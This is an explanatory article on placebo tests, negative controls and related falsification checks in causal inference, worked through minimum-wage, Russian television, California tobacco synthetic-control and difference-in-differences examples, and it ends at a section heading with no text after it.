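# Placebo tests, negative controls and other falsification checks on counterfactual estimates

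## What a placebo test can show about an unobserved outcome

A counterfactual estimate is an estimate of what an outcome would have been if a treatment had been different. A treatment here is any policy, drug, event or action whose effect is in question. Economists use counterfactual estimates to work out what a tax did to cigarette sales, and epidemiologists use them to work out how many deaths a vaccine prevented. Nobody can observe the counterfactual outcome, so researchers use falsification tests, which a method should pass if its assumptions hold and may fail if they do not. One common kind is the placebo test, in which the researcher reruns the analysis on a fake treatment, place, date or outcome where the true effect should be zero. If an effect still appears, chance or a fault in the method produced it.

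Suppose a state raises its minimum wage in January, and by December its restaurants employ 2% fewer people than a year earlier. To estimate how much of that fall the increase caused, an economist needs to know what restaurant employment would have been in December without it. She might use a neighbouring state that left its minimum wage alone. If restaurant employment there fell by 1%, she would put the effect of the policy at minus one percentage point. But this estimate could be wrong if the neighbour had a better tourist season or a different mix of restaurants. She can't check it by waiting, as she could with a weather forecast, because no one will ever observe what would have happened in the first state without the increase.

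AI systems now make claims of this sort in two ways, one of which is by analysing data. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes a researcher who puts minimum-wage datasets in a folder and tells a coding agent (a language model that can write and run programs) what she wants to know. The agent looks through the data, tries some analyses and reports the estimate it settled on. The paper cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used such agents.

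Other systems answer from what they absorbed in training, without a dataset, or play the part of the people whose reactions are being studied. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that take on a persona, such as a 30-year-old man, and then react to one version or another of a product. A system that is given data may also answer from memory. When Chou et al. (2026), in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, gave their data-analysing agent a famous job-training dataset, they had to rule out that it was reciting the published answer. An overseer, meaning the person or institution that must decide whether to accept an AI's answer, can rerun a coding agent's program on a placebo, but can only ask more questions of a model that answers from memory.

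### Effect, bias and chance

Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe (2023), in *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, set out the logic of these tests by splitting an estimate into parts:

estimate = true effect + bias + sampling error

Bias is the part of the error that does not shrink as more data of the same kind come in. Sampling error is the luck of the draw, and it does shrink. The economist's minus one might consist of a true effect of −0.3, a bias of −0.9 and a sampling error of +0.2, but she sees only the total. The placebo analysis splits in the same way:

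placebo estimate = true placebo effect + placebo bias + placebo sampling error

Suppose she repeats her comparison for the previous year, when neither state changed its minimum wage. The true effect is zero, so any nonzero estimate comes from bias or chance. An estimate of −0.8 would cast doubt on her original result.

That inference needs three assumptions. First, the true effect in the placebo year has to be zero, which it would not be if restaurants had heard about the coming rise and stopped hiring early. Second, if the main analysis is sound, the placebo analysis has to be sound as well. A hurricane that hit the neighbouring state only in the placebo year would make the test fail for a reason unrelated to the year of the policy. Third, if the main analysis has a flaw, the placebo analysis must be likely to reproduce it. Suppose the economist worries that a large factory closed in the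 same month as the wage went up. No factory closed the year before, so her placebo test would tell her nothing about the closure, however many restaurants it included. Eggers and colleagues do not require the two biases to have the same size or even the same sign, only that the placebo bias is not zero when the main bias is not zero.

Some researchers run placebo tests in settings where the flaw they worry about could not occur. One popular design compares people just above and just below a cutoff, such as pupils who narrowly won or narrowly missed a scholarship. Researchers who use it often repeat the comparison at fake cutoffs, which don't affect who gets a scholarship. The usual worry is sorting, for example that someone raised marks to get pupils over the real cutoff, and nobody has a reason to do that at a fake one. Eggers and colleagues conclude that such checks provide little evidence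 about sorting at the real cutoff. Testing many fake cutoffs can still show how often the statistical procedure finds an effect where there is none.

Epidemiologists use much the same tool, called a negative control. It is either an outcome that the study's exposure does not affect or an exposure that does not affect the study's outcome, and it shares the suspected bias. *Comparative effectiveness of two first-line, ICI-based regimens for advanced HCC*, which compares two immunotherapy regimens for liver cancer, uses knee osteoarthritis as its negative control outcome because immunotherapy should not affect it. If patients on one regimen had more knee osteoarthritis, the groups probably differed in some way that the analysis had missed.

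Unlike a placebo test, a positive control uses a case where the effect is certainly not zero, to check whether the method can detect an effect at all. The economist could look at the hourly pay of the lowest-paid workers, which a higher minimum wage ought to raise. Some check like this is needed because a method that always returned zero would pass every placebo test.

### Altering the outcome, the treatment or the population

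Eggers and colleagues sort placebo tests by which part of the main analysis the researcher alters, and their running example is a study that altered all of them. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) studied Russian analogue television that spilled over the border into Ukraine. Because of the terrain, some settlements got a good signal while their neighbours got none. Places with better reception of Russian news gave more votes to pro-Russian parties in the 2014 elections. But whoever sited the transmitters may have put them near people who already leaned towards Russia. Russian cultural ties would then be a confounder, something that influences both who gets the treatment and their outcome.

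For a placebo outcome, Peisakhin and Rozenas replaced votes with characteristics that predate the broadcasts, such as the percentage of Russian speakers in a precinct. The broadcasts could not have changed these characteristics, so the true effect is zero. If signal quality still predicted the percentage of Russian speakers, after allowing for distance to the border and for district, that would strengthen the worry about siting. Researchers call this a balance test. Placebo outcomes that come after the treatment need more justification. Dube, Dube and García-Ponce studied how the availability of assault weapons in the United States affected murders in nearby Mexican towns. They used suicides and accidental deaths as placebo outcomes, but gun laws could in principle affect those too.

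The placebo treatment was the signal for Russian sports and entertainment channels, which came from different transmitters than the news. Precincts with better sports reception did not support pro-Russian parties more strongly. This test assumes that sport does not sway votes, but other studies have found cases where it does. The analyst must also hold the news signal constant, because news and sports transmitters may share locations for reasons unrelated to voting. Sports reception would then correlate with pro-Russian voting merely because it correlates with news reception.

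The placebo population consisted of Ukrainians with satellite television, who did not depend on the terrestrial signal. Signal quality was unrelated to support for Russia in this group. It is fairly safe to assume that the signal had no effect on them, but less safe to assume that they resemble the main population in their confounding. Eggers and colleagues point out that satellite owners may be richer and more mobile. If mobility weakens the link between where people live and how they feel about Russia, the confounding could be present in the main population but nearly absent among satellite owners, and the test would not detect it. Chen's study of whether American disaster relief made recipients more likely to vote in November 2004 had a neater placebo population. Chen repeated the comparison among people who applied for aid after the election, when aid could no longer affect whether they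 had voted.

Adjusting for the share of Russian speakers in the main analysis is often better than using it as a test. But a variable left out of the adjustment can provide evidence on whether the other adjustments were enough, and a researcher who adjusts for every variable she has loses that evidence. Some variables are useful only for testing, because they do not affect the outcome but are correlated with an unmeasured confounder.

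In their *Supporting Information for "Placebo Tests for Causal Inference"*, Eggers and colleagues list 110 placebo tests published in four leading political science journals between 2009 and 2018. They classify 64 as altering the outcome, 34 the treatment and 12 the population. The list includes only a sample of the simplest balance and fake-cutoff tests.

Nearly all of these tests look for bias, but a placebo test can also show that a method understates how much results vary by chance. Achen and Bartels had found that beach counties in New Jersey turned against Woodrow Wilson in 1916, after a series of shark attacks, and calculated that chance would produce such a large divergence about 1% of the time. Fowler and Hall ran the same analysis on 593 combinations of state and election year in which no shark attacked anyone. They found a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance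 should produce less than 5% of the time, in 27% of them, and an estimate larger than the one for 1916 in 32%. Voting in coastal and inland counties evidently diverges for many reasons. The comparison with New Jersey assumes that it diverged as much in Wilson's day as in the rest of the period from 1872 to 2012.

### How much a pass is worth

Like a medical test, a placebo test makes errors in both directions. Its size is the probability that it fails a sound method, and researchers usually set this at 0.05. Its power is the probability that it fails a flawed one. A test is informative only if its power exceeds its size. Given the results of several independent tests, Bayes' rule yields the odds that the method is sound rather than flawed in the suspected way:

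odds after = odds before × (size ÷ power)^failures × ((1 − size) ÷ (1 − power))^passes

Say that, before any test, the method is as likely to be sound as flawed. With power of 0.3, a single pass multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.36, and the probability that the method is sound goes from 50% to 58%. With power of 0.8, the multiplier is 0.95 ÷ 0.2, or 4.75, and the probability goes to 83%. Other results follow from the same formula:

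| Result, starting from 50% with size 0.05 | Power 0.3 | Power 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 58% | 83% |
| One failure | 14% | 6% |
| Five passes | 82% | over 99% |
| Four passes and one failure | 36% | 97% |

In the last row, a single failure among five strong tests is more likely to be a false alarm, because a flawed method would almost never pass the other four. A flawed method would quite often pass four of five weak tests, so in that case the failure is stronger evidence than the passes.

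Eggers and colleagues regard the formula as a guide to reasoning and do not expect anyone to fill in exact numbers, because power depends on the size of the bias. With the usual 5% threshold, a test has power of about 0.3 against a bias 1.4 times the standard error of the placebo estimate (the typical size of its sampling error), and about 0.8 against a bias 2.8 times the standard error. If the economist's placebo estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, her test will miss a bias of 1.4 points about seven times in ten, even though a bias of that size is larger than the whole effect she reported.

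The 82% for five weak passes also depends on the tests being independent. She could run her comparison for five earlier years and pass every time, but none of those years contains the factory closure. A test that cannot detect a flaw has power no greater than its size against that flaw, so a pass leaves the odds unchanged, and the probability stays at 50% however many years she adds. Tests that can detect the flaw may still overlap. If the five always passed or failed together, five passes would provide the same evidence as one, and the probability would be 58%. These figures also assume that she reports every test she ran.

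### Why "not significant" does not mean "no bias"

Researchers tend to declare a design valid when a placebo test finds nothing statistically significant. Hartman and Hidalgo (2018), in *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests*, object that this rewards small samples, because having less data makes standard errors larger and a significant result less likely.

Hartman and Hidalgo demonstrate the problem with data on young Ugandans, some of whom the Lord's Resistance Army had abducted. The rebels targeted somewhat older children, so the two groups differed in age. Hartman and Hidalgo randomly dropped more and more of the non-abducted group, which leaves the age gap the same on average. As they dropped more, the groups passed the standard balance test more often.

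An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher presumes that there is a difference large enough to matter and needs enough data to reject that presumption. She first chooses a margin within which a difference would be harmless, say half a percentage point of employment. She then tests whether the bias could be below −0.5 and whether it could be above +0.5, and passes only if she can reject both. Suppose her placebo estimate is 0.1. With a standard error of 1.0, she would easily pass the standard test but fail the equivalence test, because her data would be consistent with biases of more than a point in either direction. With a standard error of 0.2, she would pass both. In the Ugandan simulation, the equivalence test kept finding the groups different until 85 to 90% of the comparison group had been removed, and even then it was wrong only a few times.

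Hartman and Hidalgo tested one background characteristic from each of ten natural experiments in the social sciences. Nine passed the standard balance test, but only five passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, and one of those was borderline. Four studies had too little data to show either that the groups differed or that they were alike.

Researchers can disagree about the right margin, so Hartman and Hidalgo recommend that they also report the smallest margin their data would support and defend that number. Eggers and colleagues consider equivalence testing reasonable but add that an imprecise test is uninformative whichever hypothesis is treated as the null.

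Reversing the burden of proof also has a limit. Suppose a researcher has an experiment to compare with her observational estimates, and wants to certify that the estimates are close to the truth for every type of person. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2025) proves that no test can do this without further assumptions. For any set of small errors, there is another set that looks almost the same in the data but has a large spike for some narrow group of people. A test that wrongly certifies bad estimates at most 5% of the time will therefore certify good ones at most 5% of the time. The experiment can still expose bad estimates, and it can certify good ones if the researcher assumes that errors vary smoothly from one type of person to the next. The theorem does not rule out the equivalence tests above, because they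 compare averages, which a narrow spike hardly moves.

Readers can also mistake a difference in significance for a difference between estimates. Suppose the main estimate is −2.2 and the placebo estimate is −1.4, each with a standard error of 1.0. The main result is significant and the placebo result is not, but the estimates differ by only 0.8, and if they are independent that difference has a standard error of 1.4. The data therefore give no good reason to think that the two differ. The placebo estimate is easily consistent with a bias of −2.2, which would account for the entire main result. In a published study of whether democracies are quicker to adopt a climate policy, as Eggers and colleagues note, one placebo estimate was larger than the main effect, but the test "passed" because the placebo estimate's standard error was large.

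A placebo test looks for bias in the placebo case, so it does not strictly have to show that the placebo estimate differs from the main estimate. Readers need to see, alongside the main estimate, the range of biases that the placebo result does not rule out, so that they can judge whether bias could account for the whole estimate.

### When a placebo test fails

With enough data, even a trivial imbalance will fail the standard test. Brady and McNulty studied how turnout changed when Los Angeles moved the polling places of millions of voters. Before the change, voters whose polling place would move and those whose polling place would not differed by about 60 yards in how far they lived from their polling places, and this difference was highly statistically significant. When Hartman and Hidalgo ran an equivalence test with a margin of 98 yards, the design passed easily. No statistical test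 can settle whether 60 yards matters, because that depends on the voters.

A sound method can fail a placebo test by chance, and one that faces five independent tests of size 0.05 will fail at least one of them 23% of the time. How much a failure should reduce confidence in a method also depends on how likely the method was to be sound before the test. If that probability was 90%, failing one such test with power of 0.3 lowers it to 60%, which justifies a closer look but hardly justifies discarding the study. Discarding every study that fails can also distort the results of those that remain.

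A placebo test may also fail because of a problem that affects only the placebo analysis. *Negative controls*, a review, lists measurement error and missing data among the possible causes, and warns that a control can also look clean because two opposing biases cancel. *Negative controls and how to use them*, a guidance paper, therefore advises researchers to write down in advance which bias they suspect and in which direction it should shift the control result. A failure in the predicted direction is more informative than an unexplained one.

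If the bias is real, the researcher may be able to subtract it. *The Role of Placebo Samples in Observational Studies* (Ye, Chen and Zhang, 2022) discusses work on whether minimum wages and tax credits for low earners reduce deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide. College graduates rarely hold minimum-wage jobs or qualify for the credit, so they can serve as a placebo population. Any apparent effect among them is an estimate of the bias, which the researcher can subtract from the estimate for everyone else. In simulations where the true effect was 1, the ordinary analysis overshot by about 1.2. Subtraction removed the error when the statistical model was right, and left an error of about −0.36 when the model omitted a relevant term. Subtraction requires a much stronger assumption than the placebo test does, because the confounding must be exactly as large among graduates as among the people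 the policy was meant to help. If a recession raised deaths among low earners but barely affected graduates, most of its effect would remain after the subtraction.

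## California's tobacco programme and its synthetic control

In November 1988 Californians voted for Proposition 99, which raised the state's cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack from January 1989 and spent the money on health, anti-smoking education and advertising. It also led to many local bans on smoking in restaurants and workplaces. Over the next decade cigarette sales per person in California more than halved. But sales were already falling before 1989, and in other states too, so the fall alone does not show what the programme achieved.

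The economist with the minimum-wage question had one neighbouring state for comparison, whereas *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) used 38 states. The paper combined them using the synthetic control method, which builds the counterfactual as a weighted average of untreated places, and then used the same states as placebos.

### Building a synthetic California

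The data are annual cigarette sales per person, in packs, from 1970 to 2000. Abadie and colleagues wanted comparison states without a large tobacco programme. They therefore left out Massachusetts, Arizona, Oregon and Florida, which started their own programmes after 1988, and seven states that raised their cigarette taxes by 50 cents or more between 1989 and 2000. They also left out the District of Columbia.

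A plain average of the remaining 38 states would make a poor counterfactual. In 1988 it was 114 packs, compared with 90 in California, and Californian sales had begun to fall in the late 1970s while sales in the rest of the country were still rising. The synthetic control method instead gives each state a weight. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so the result is a weighted average of real states and can't lie outside their range.

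A computer program chooses the weights in two layers. It starts from seven predictors of smoking: the price of cigarettes, income, the share of people aged 15 to 24, beer consumption, and cigarette sales in 1975, 1980 and 1988. Given how much each predictor counts, the program finds the blend of states that is closest to California. It then adjusts how much each predictor counts until the blend follows California's actual sales from 1970 to 1988 as closely as possible. The calculation uses no sales figures from after 1988, so a researcher can fix the weights before she sees the result. For California they came out as:

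synthetic California = 0.334 × Utah + 0.234 × Nevada + 0.199 × Montana + 0.164 × Colorado + 0.069 × Connecticut

The other 33 states received a weight of zero. The blend matches California much better than the plain average does:

| | California | Synthetic California | Average of 38 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packs per person, 1975 | 127.1 | 127.0 | 132.8 |
| Packs per person, 1980 | 120.2 | 120.4 | 136.6 |
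| Packs per person, 1988 | 90.1 | 91.6 | 114.2 |
| Price per pack (cents) | 89.4 | 89.4 | 87.3 |
| Beer per person (gallons) | 24.3 | 24.2 | 23.8 |

Income is the exception, with synthetic California about 20% poorer than the real state, because income did little to help predict cigarette sales and the fitting algorithm gave it almost no weight.

The estimated effect in each year is the gap between California's actual sales and those of the blend. The two diverge soon after 1988. The gap averages almost 20 packs per person from 1989 to 2000, a reduction of about 25%, and reaches about 26 packs by 2000. An earlier regression study by Fichtenberg and Glantz estimated an effect of about 14 packs in 1997. Abadie and colleagues, who found 24 for that year, attribute part of the difference to the comparison group, since the earlier study used the rest of the country, including states with similar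 programmes.

### What the fit before 1989 can show

Pre-period fit is how closely the estimated counterfactual follows the real outcome before the treatment began. It is a falsification test because a programme that started in 1989 should not have changed sales in 1980, so any gap before then is error. Abadie and colleagues measure this error by averaging the squared gaps from 1970 to 1988. The average is about 3 for California, or a typical miss of 1.7 packs, and 3,437 for New Hampshire. New Hampshire sold more cigarettes per person than any of the other states in every year before the programme, so no weighted average of them could match its sales. Abadie and colleagues recommend against using the method where the fit is poor.

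A good fit over many years is evidence about influences that nobody measured. The argument starts from a model of sales in any state and year:

sales without the programme = national trend + measured characteristics + (unmeasured traits × their influence that year) + short-lived shock

Suppose that Californians care more about their health than other Americans do, so that each new warning about smoking reduces sales more in California. A blend of less health-conscious states might match California's sales in one year by luck, but its sales would then fall more slowly as warnings accumulated. To match California for 19 years, a blend needs roughly California's mix of traits, and it should then respond to the warnings of the 1990s much as California would have without the programme. Abadie and colleagues prove that, if some blend matches the earlier outcomes and characteristics exactly, the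 limit on its bias shrinks as the number of earlier years grows relative to the size of the short-lived shocks. The proof requires the unmeasured influences to have varied before the treatment, because a match on earlier sales can't account for a trait that first affected sales in 1993.

A close fit can also come from overfitting, in which the weights match short-lived shocks that will not recur. Overfitting is easy with 38 weights to choose and only 19 years to match, although the ban on negative weights limits it. The researcher also measures the fit on the same years she used to choose the weights, so even a flawed blend can easily fit well.

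An analyst can make the check harder by fitting the weights on some of the early years and measuring the error on the rest. Spruk (2026), in *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit*, fitted weights for California on 1970 to 1979 and examined the gap from 1980 to 1988. The typical gap rose from 0.34 packs in the 1970s to 2.5 in the 1980s, so a near-perfect fit in the first period guaranteed little about the second. This is a re-analysis of the data rather than a replication, because Spruk used only the sales figures, without the other predictors, and allowed for a constant difference in level between California and its synthetic control.

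Researchers can also obtain a flattering result through their choice of predictors. In *Cherry Picking with Synthetic Controls*, Ferman, Pinto and Possebom (2018) examined whether the lack of guidance on that choice lets researchers search for the specification they like, and Spruk cites them as showing that it does. In the California study, adding predictors such as unemployment, poverty and crime left the results virtually unchanged.

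### Placebos in space

A placebo test in space applies the method to a place that never had the treatment, as if it had. In an earlier study of the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country, Abadie and Gardeazabal ran this test on Catalonia, which had seen much less terrorism. For California, Abadie and colleagues ran it on each of the 38 comparison states. They pretended that the state had adopted Proposition 99, moved California into the comparison group and built a synthetic version of that state. None of the 38 had a large tobacco programme, so the gaps after 1988 between each state and its synthetic version show how wrong the method can be when there is no effect. Fowler and Hall's shark-attack study uses the same reasoning.

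Some states have large gaps after 1988 merely because their blends never fitted. To allow for this, Abadie and colleagues divide each state's later error by its earlier one:

error ratio = average squared gap, 1989–2000 ÷ average squared gap, 1970–1988

California's ratio is about 130, higher than any other state's. Since its earlier error was about 3, its later error must be about 390, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 20 packs.

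The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the programme had no effect. Here it comes from California's rank:

p-value = number of states, including California, with a ratio at least as high as California's ÷ 39

If there was no effect and each of the 39 states was equally likely to rank first, California would do so with probability 1/39, or 0.026. This is the smallest p-value the design can produce, however large the effect, because the count of states ranked at least as high as California always includes California itself. If one placebo state had ranked higher, the p-value would have been 2/39, or 0.051, just over the usual 5% threshold. The result could therefore be significant only if California ranked first, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

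Smaller comparison groups raise the lowest p-value a placebo test can produce. A well-known study of German reunification compares West Germany with 16 other countries, so its p-value can't fall below 1/17, or 0.059. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (Lei and Sudijono, 2024) develops a version of the test that permits inference at significance levels below one divided by the number of units.

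Abadie and colleagues also compared the gaps without dividing by the earlier error, after dropping the states with the worst fit. Dropping states whose earlier error was more than 20 times California's left 34 placebos. A limit of five times left 29, and a limit of twice left 19. California stood out more clearly as the limit tightened, and in the last comparison it had the largest fall of the 20 states, which gives a p-value of 5%.

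Ferman and Pinto (2017), in *Placebo Tests for Synthetic Controls*, object that this procedure removes only placebos that fit worse than the treated unit. Placebos that fit better stay in, and because their gaps after treatment tend to be smaller, they can make the treated unit look more unusual than it is. They suggest keeping every placebo and rescaling its gaps by its error before treatment.

Liu and Xu (2026) prove in *Unit-Level Conformal Inference for Panel Counterfactuals* that the placebo test wrongly reports an effect no more often than its stated rate if the states' errors are comparable and the researcher treats all the states alike. Their proof does not cover tests that drop badly fitting states, because California's own fit then determines which states it is compared with. This problem does not affect the figure of 0.026, which is based on all 38 placebos.

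### Placebos in time

A placebo in time keeps the place and moves the treatment to an earlier date. Spruk's split of the Californian data is in effect such a test, with a fake programme in 1980. The typical gap rose from 0.34 to 2.5 packs, an error ratio of about 54, although there was no programme in that period. So a ratio of 130 means little until the researcher has compared it with the ratios of other states.

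In a fake-date test on the German case, Spruk fitted weights for West Germany on national income per person from 1960 to 1975, then followed the gap between West Germany and its blend from 1976 to 1990. Reunification came in October 1990, so nearly all of that gap should be error. The typical gap was $17 in the first period and $857 in the second, because West German income was rising relative to the blend.

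The estimated effect of reunification depends on what would otherwise have happened to that rise. If the gap would have returned to its 1976–1990 average, reunification raised annual income by $629 per person. If the gap would have kept growing linearly, reunification lowered it by $2,112. A researcher who looked only at the close fit from 1960 to 1975 would have had no reason to doubt even the sign of the effect.

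Liu and Xu ran a less demanding version of the test on California and West Germany. For each of the last four years before the treatment, they fitted the weights on all earlier years, predicted that one year, and compared the error with the errors for other states or countries. Neither case was unusual in any of the four years. This is compatible with Spruk's result, because a slow drift adds little error over one year but a lot over fifteen. The Californian study predicted sales up to 12 years ahead, so the longer test is closer to how the method was used.

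### Could California have swapped places with the others?

The ranking depends on exchangeability, the assumption that California could have swapped places with the placebo states, so that their errors are comparable. A lottery among the states would have guaranteed this, but California's voters chose the programme, and people there already bought 22.5 fewer packs a year than the national average. Abadie and colleagues acknowledge that random assignment is a restrictive condition, but they consider the ranking informative as long as there was no reason to expect an unusual gap in California without the programme.

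Firpo and Possebom (2018), in *Synthetic Control Method*, show how to measure the dependence on equal chances. Suppose that California was Φ times as likely as each other state to adopt the programme. Because California ranks first, its p-value becomes:

p-value = Φ ÷ (Φ + 38)

The p-value is the original 0.026 when Φ = 1, rises to 2/40, or 0.05, when Φ = 2, and reaches 0.10 when Φ = 4.2. If California was more than twice as likely as a typical state to pass a tobacco law, which is plausible because it led the movement, the result is no longer significant at the 5% level.

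Hahn and Shi (2017), in *Synthetic Control and Inference*, question the placebo test by holding the treated state fixed and imagining that history repeats with new shocks. The test then relies on the estimates behaving the same way whichever state is treated. There is little reason to expect this, because each state has its own blend, and a blend of two states is noisier than a blend of ten. In their simulations the test's false-positive rate was often wrong, especially when the blend failed to match the treated unit's unmeasured traits. Abadie replied that the test usually relies on imagined random assignment, which provides the needed symmetry. A referee added that nobody should use a synthetic control that can't follow the treated unit's earlier path, as in the simulations with the largest errors. Both replies are fair, but the first helps little with California, where voters chose the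 programme.

Hahn and Shi did not use the error ratio in their simulations, and Ferman and Pinto find that it removes much of the distortion, but not all. If overfitting makes the earlier errors too small, dividing by them does not correct the later ones properly. Selection is another problem, because researchers go ahead only when the treated unit fits well but accept placebos with any fit. In one simulated setting, the treated unit fit well only 13% of the time, and in those cases a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate had a rate of 10.3%. California's earlier error of 3 was half the median of the placebo states. With an earlier error of 6 and the same sales after 1988, its ratio would have been 65.

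Liu and Xu require that, without the programme, California would have been no harder to predict than the other states, but they do not require random assignment. When they ranked the states by the size of their average gap, without dividing by the error from before the programme, California came third of 39, with a p-value of 0.077. Their analysis also differs from the 2010 study because they chose the weights using only the sales figures. To find the range of plausible effects, they added each supposed effect back to California's sales, repeated the test and kept the values that it did not reject at the 10% level. These ranged from a reduction of 4.0 packs to a reduction of 35.1. A more cautious procedure, which leaves out California together with one other state at a time, gives a range from a reduction of 45.0 packs to an increase of 6.0.

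They also simulated what happens when the premise fails. In a panel of 39 units where the treated unit resembled the others, intervals meant to contain the true effect 90% of the time did so, to within simulation error. When they made the treated unit much more sensitive than any other to an influence that drifted over time, the cautious intervals for synthetic control contained the true effect only 21% of the time. California's fit before 1989 was not unusually bad for a state, so it showed no sign of this problem. But checking the earlier fit can miss a state just outside the range of the others, or an influence that had not yet begun to change.

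Spruk's analysis also makes the programme's effect look much less certain than its first place among 39 states suggests. If the gap between California and its blend had stayed at its average for the 1980s, the programme reduced sales by 15.0 packs a year. But California was already drifting below its blend, and if that drift would have continued in a straight line, the reduction was 8.1 packs, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 15.1. The interval includes zero once the slope of the gap can change by more than 0.017 packs per year from one year to the next. The slopes for 34 of the 38 placebo states changed by more than that, though Spruk treats this count as descriptive because it comes from curves fitted to noisy gaps. Fitting the weights up to 1982 instead of 1979 gives an interval from a reduction of 14.2 packs to an increase of 14.0.

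### Events that affect only California

In November 1998, a settlement led tobacco companies to raise prices by 45 cents a pack nationwide. The increase affected all 39 states, so synthetic California reflects it too. But California also raised its own cigarette tax by 50 cents in January 1999, under Proposition 10, a separate ballot measure. Abadie and colleagues had excluded seven states for tax rises of that size, but they could not exclude California. The gaps for 1999 and 2000 therefore combine the effects of the tobacco programme and Proposition 10.

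The placebo tests cannot separate them, because none of the 38 states raised its tax by as much and a fake date before 1989 comes too early to capture the rise. As with the factory closure in the minimum-wage example, the tests have no power to detect this flaw.

An event that affects only California can even produce the lowest possible p-value. Liu and Xu show this with difference-in-differences, a simpler method that compares the change in one state with the average change in the others. Suppose Proposition 99 did nothing, but some other event cut California's sales by 19 packs and affected no other state. The method would estimate an effect of −19 for California. Each placebo state's 38 comparison states include California, so its estimate would be off by only 19/38, or half a pack. California would rank first of 39, with a p-value of 0.026.

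More years of pre-treatment data do not solve the problem. Ferman and Pinto simulated 20 units in which an unmeasured influence affected the treated unit and only one other. The treatment had no effect, but the influence shifted by two standard deviations when treatment began. The error-ratio test, run at the 5% level, gave a false positive in 32% of the simulations with 20 pre-treatment periods and in 42% of those with 100.

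Proposition 10's tax rise in 1999 cannot account for most of the estimated gap of 26 packs in 2000, because the gap had already reached 24 packs in 1997. California's 1994 law banning smoking in enclosed workplaces is harder to rule out. In Liu and Xu's year-by-year analysis, the less cautious intervals exclude zero in only five of the 12 years, all from 1994 onwards. Whether to count the ban as part of the programme's effect depends on the question. Proposition 99 did encourage the local bans that preceded the state law. But another state could not use a gap that includes the effect of a workplace ban to estimate what a 25-cent tax and an advertising campaign would achieve.

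The programme could also have distorted the data. The sales figures come from tax receipts, so if smokers responded to the higher tax by buying smuggled cigarettes, recorded sales would fall further than smoking did. The placebo states had no such programme to provoke smuggling, so the placebo tests can't detect this bias either. Abadie and colleagues instead cite studies which found that most Californians live too far from places with cheaper cigarettes to buy many there, and they argue that only a massive increase in smuggling could explain a gap this large.

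## State policies compared by difference-in-differences

In the minimum-wage example, the economist compared the change in one state with the change in its neighbour. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose that she counts restaurant jobs per 1,000 adults and gets these figures:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that raised its minimum wage | 50.0 | 49.0 | −1.0 |
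| Neighbouring state | 40.0 | 39.6 | −0.4 |

Her estimate is the difference between the two changes:

estimate = (49.0 − 50.0) − (39.6 − 40.0) = −0.6

The neighbour had ten fewer jobs per 1,000 adults from the start. That isn't a problem here because she uses only the neighbour's change, but it would be for synthetic control, which needs a blend of states at the same level as the treated one. She subtracts the 0.4 jobs that the neighbour lost from her own state's starting level of 50.0, which gives a counterfactual of 49.6. Mendez does the same arithmetic in *Sensitivity Analysis for Parallel Trends in Difference-in-Differences Using honestdid in Stata* for Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Insurance coverage rose by 12.64 percentage points in states that expanded the programme and by 6.46 points in the comparison states, so the estimated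 effect is 6.18 points.

The calculation is right only under parallel trends, the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment. If the economist's state would have lost 0.9 jobs per 1,000 adults anyway, the true effect was −0.1 and the other −0.5 is bias:

bias = change the treated state would have had without the policy − change in the untreated state

Nobody can observe how jobs in the treated state would have changed without the policy. The parallel-trends assumption also depends on whether changes are measured in jobs per 1,000 adults or in percentages. Jobs in the neighbouring state fell by 0.4 per 1,000 adults, which is 1%. If the economist expects equal percentage changes, her counterfactual is 49.5 instead of 49.6. Trends cannot be parallel on both scales here, so she needs a reason to prefer one of them.

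Researchers test difference-in-differences in two main ways. They invent policies and see how often the method finds an effect, or they check whether outcomes in the groups being compared were already diverging before the real policy began.

### Fake laws and false alarms

Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, invented laws and estimated their effect on women's wages. Their data came from a large American survey and covered about 540,000 working women aged 25 to 50, in 50 states, from 1979 to 1999. For each fake law, they randomly picked a year between 1985 and 1995 and 25 states, and treated the law as in force in those states from that year on. They repeated this at least 200 times.

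Since the laws did not exist, a test at the 5% level should have found an effect about 5% of the time, but it found one 67.5% of the time. This was partly because women in the same state and year share a local economy, so their wages are not independent. When Bertrand and colleagues allowed for this, the rate was still 44%.

Most of the remaining excess came from correlation over time. If wages in Ohio are unusually high one year, they tend to be high the next year too. In these data, the correlation between a state's deviations was 0.51 one year apart and 0.33 three years apart. The usual standard error formula treats each year as new information, so if Ohio happens to enter a good spell around the date of a fake law, the formula counts every year of that spell as further evidence that the law raised wages.

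Bertrand and colleagues checked this explanation by varying the laws and the data. The false-positive rate dropped to 5% when a fake law switched on and off at random dates instead of staying in force. It also fell with fewer years of data, to 15% with seven years and about 5% with two. When they generated artificial wages with strong correlation over time and no real laws or state trends, the rate was still 37%.

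They also ran a positive control by adding a 2% rise to wages in the affected states. In one version of the experiment, the estimated effect was significant in 66% of trials with the rise and 49% of those without it. A significant result was therefore only 1.35 times as likely with an effect as without one. For a reader who thought the two cases equally likely beforehand, a significant result would raise the probability of an effect from 50% to about 58%.

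Of 92 difference-in-differences papers that six journals published between 1990 and 2000, 65 were open to this problem and only five tried to correct for it. Four of those five used a correction that, on the wage data, left a false-positive rate of 24%. A researcher with data on many states can do better by calculating standard errors that allow for any pattern of correlation within a state. If there are few states, she can average the years into one period before the law and one after. She can also compare her real estimate directly with the estimates for fake laws, much as Abadie and colleagues ranked California among the placebo states.

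### Thirteen methods and 134,000 fake events

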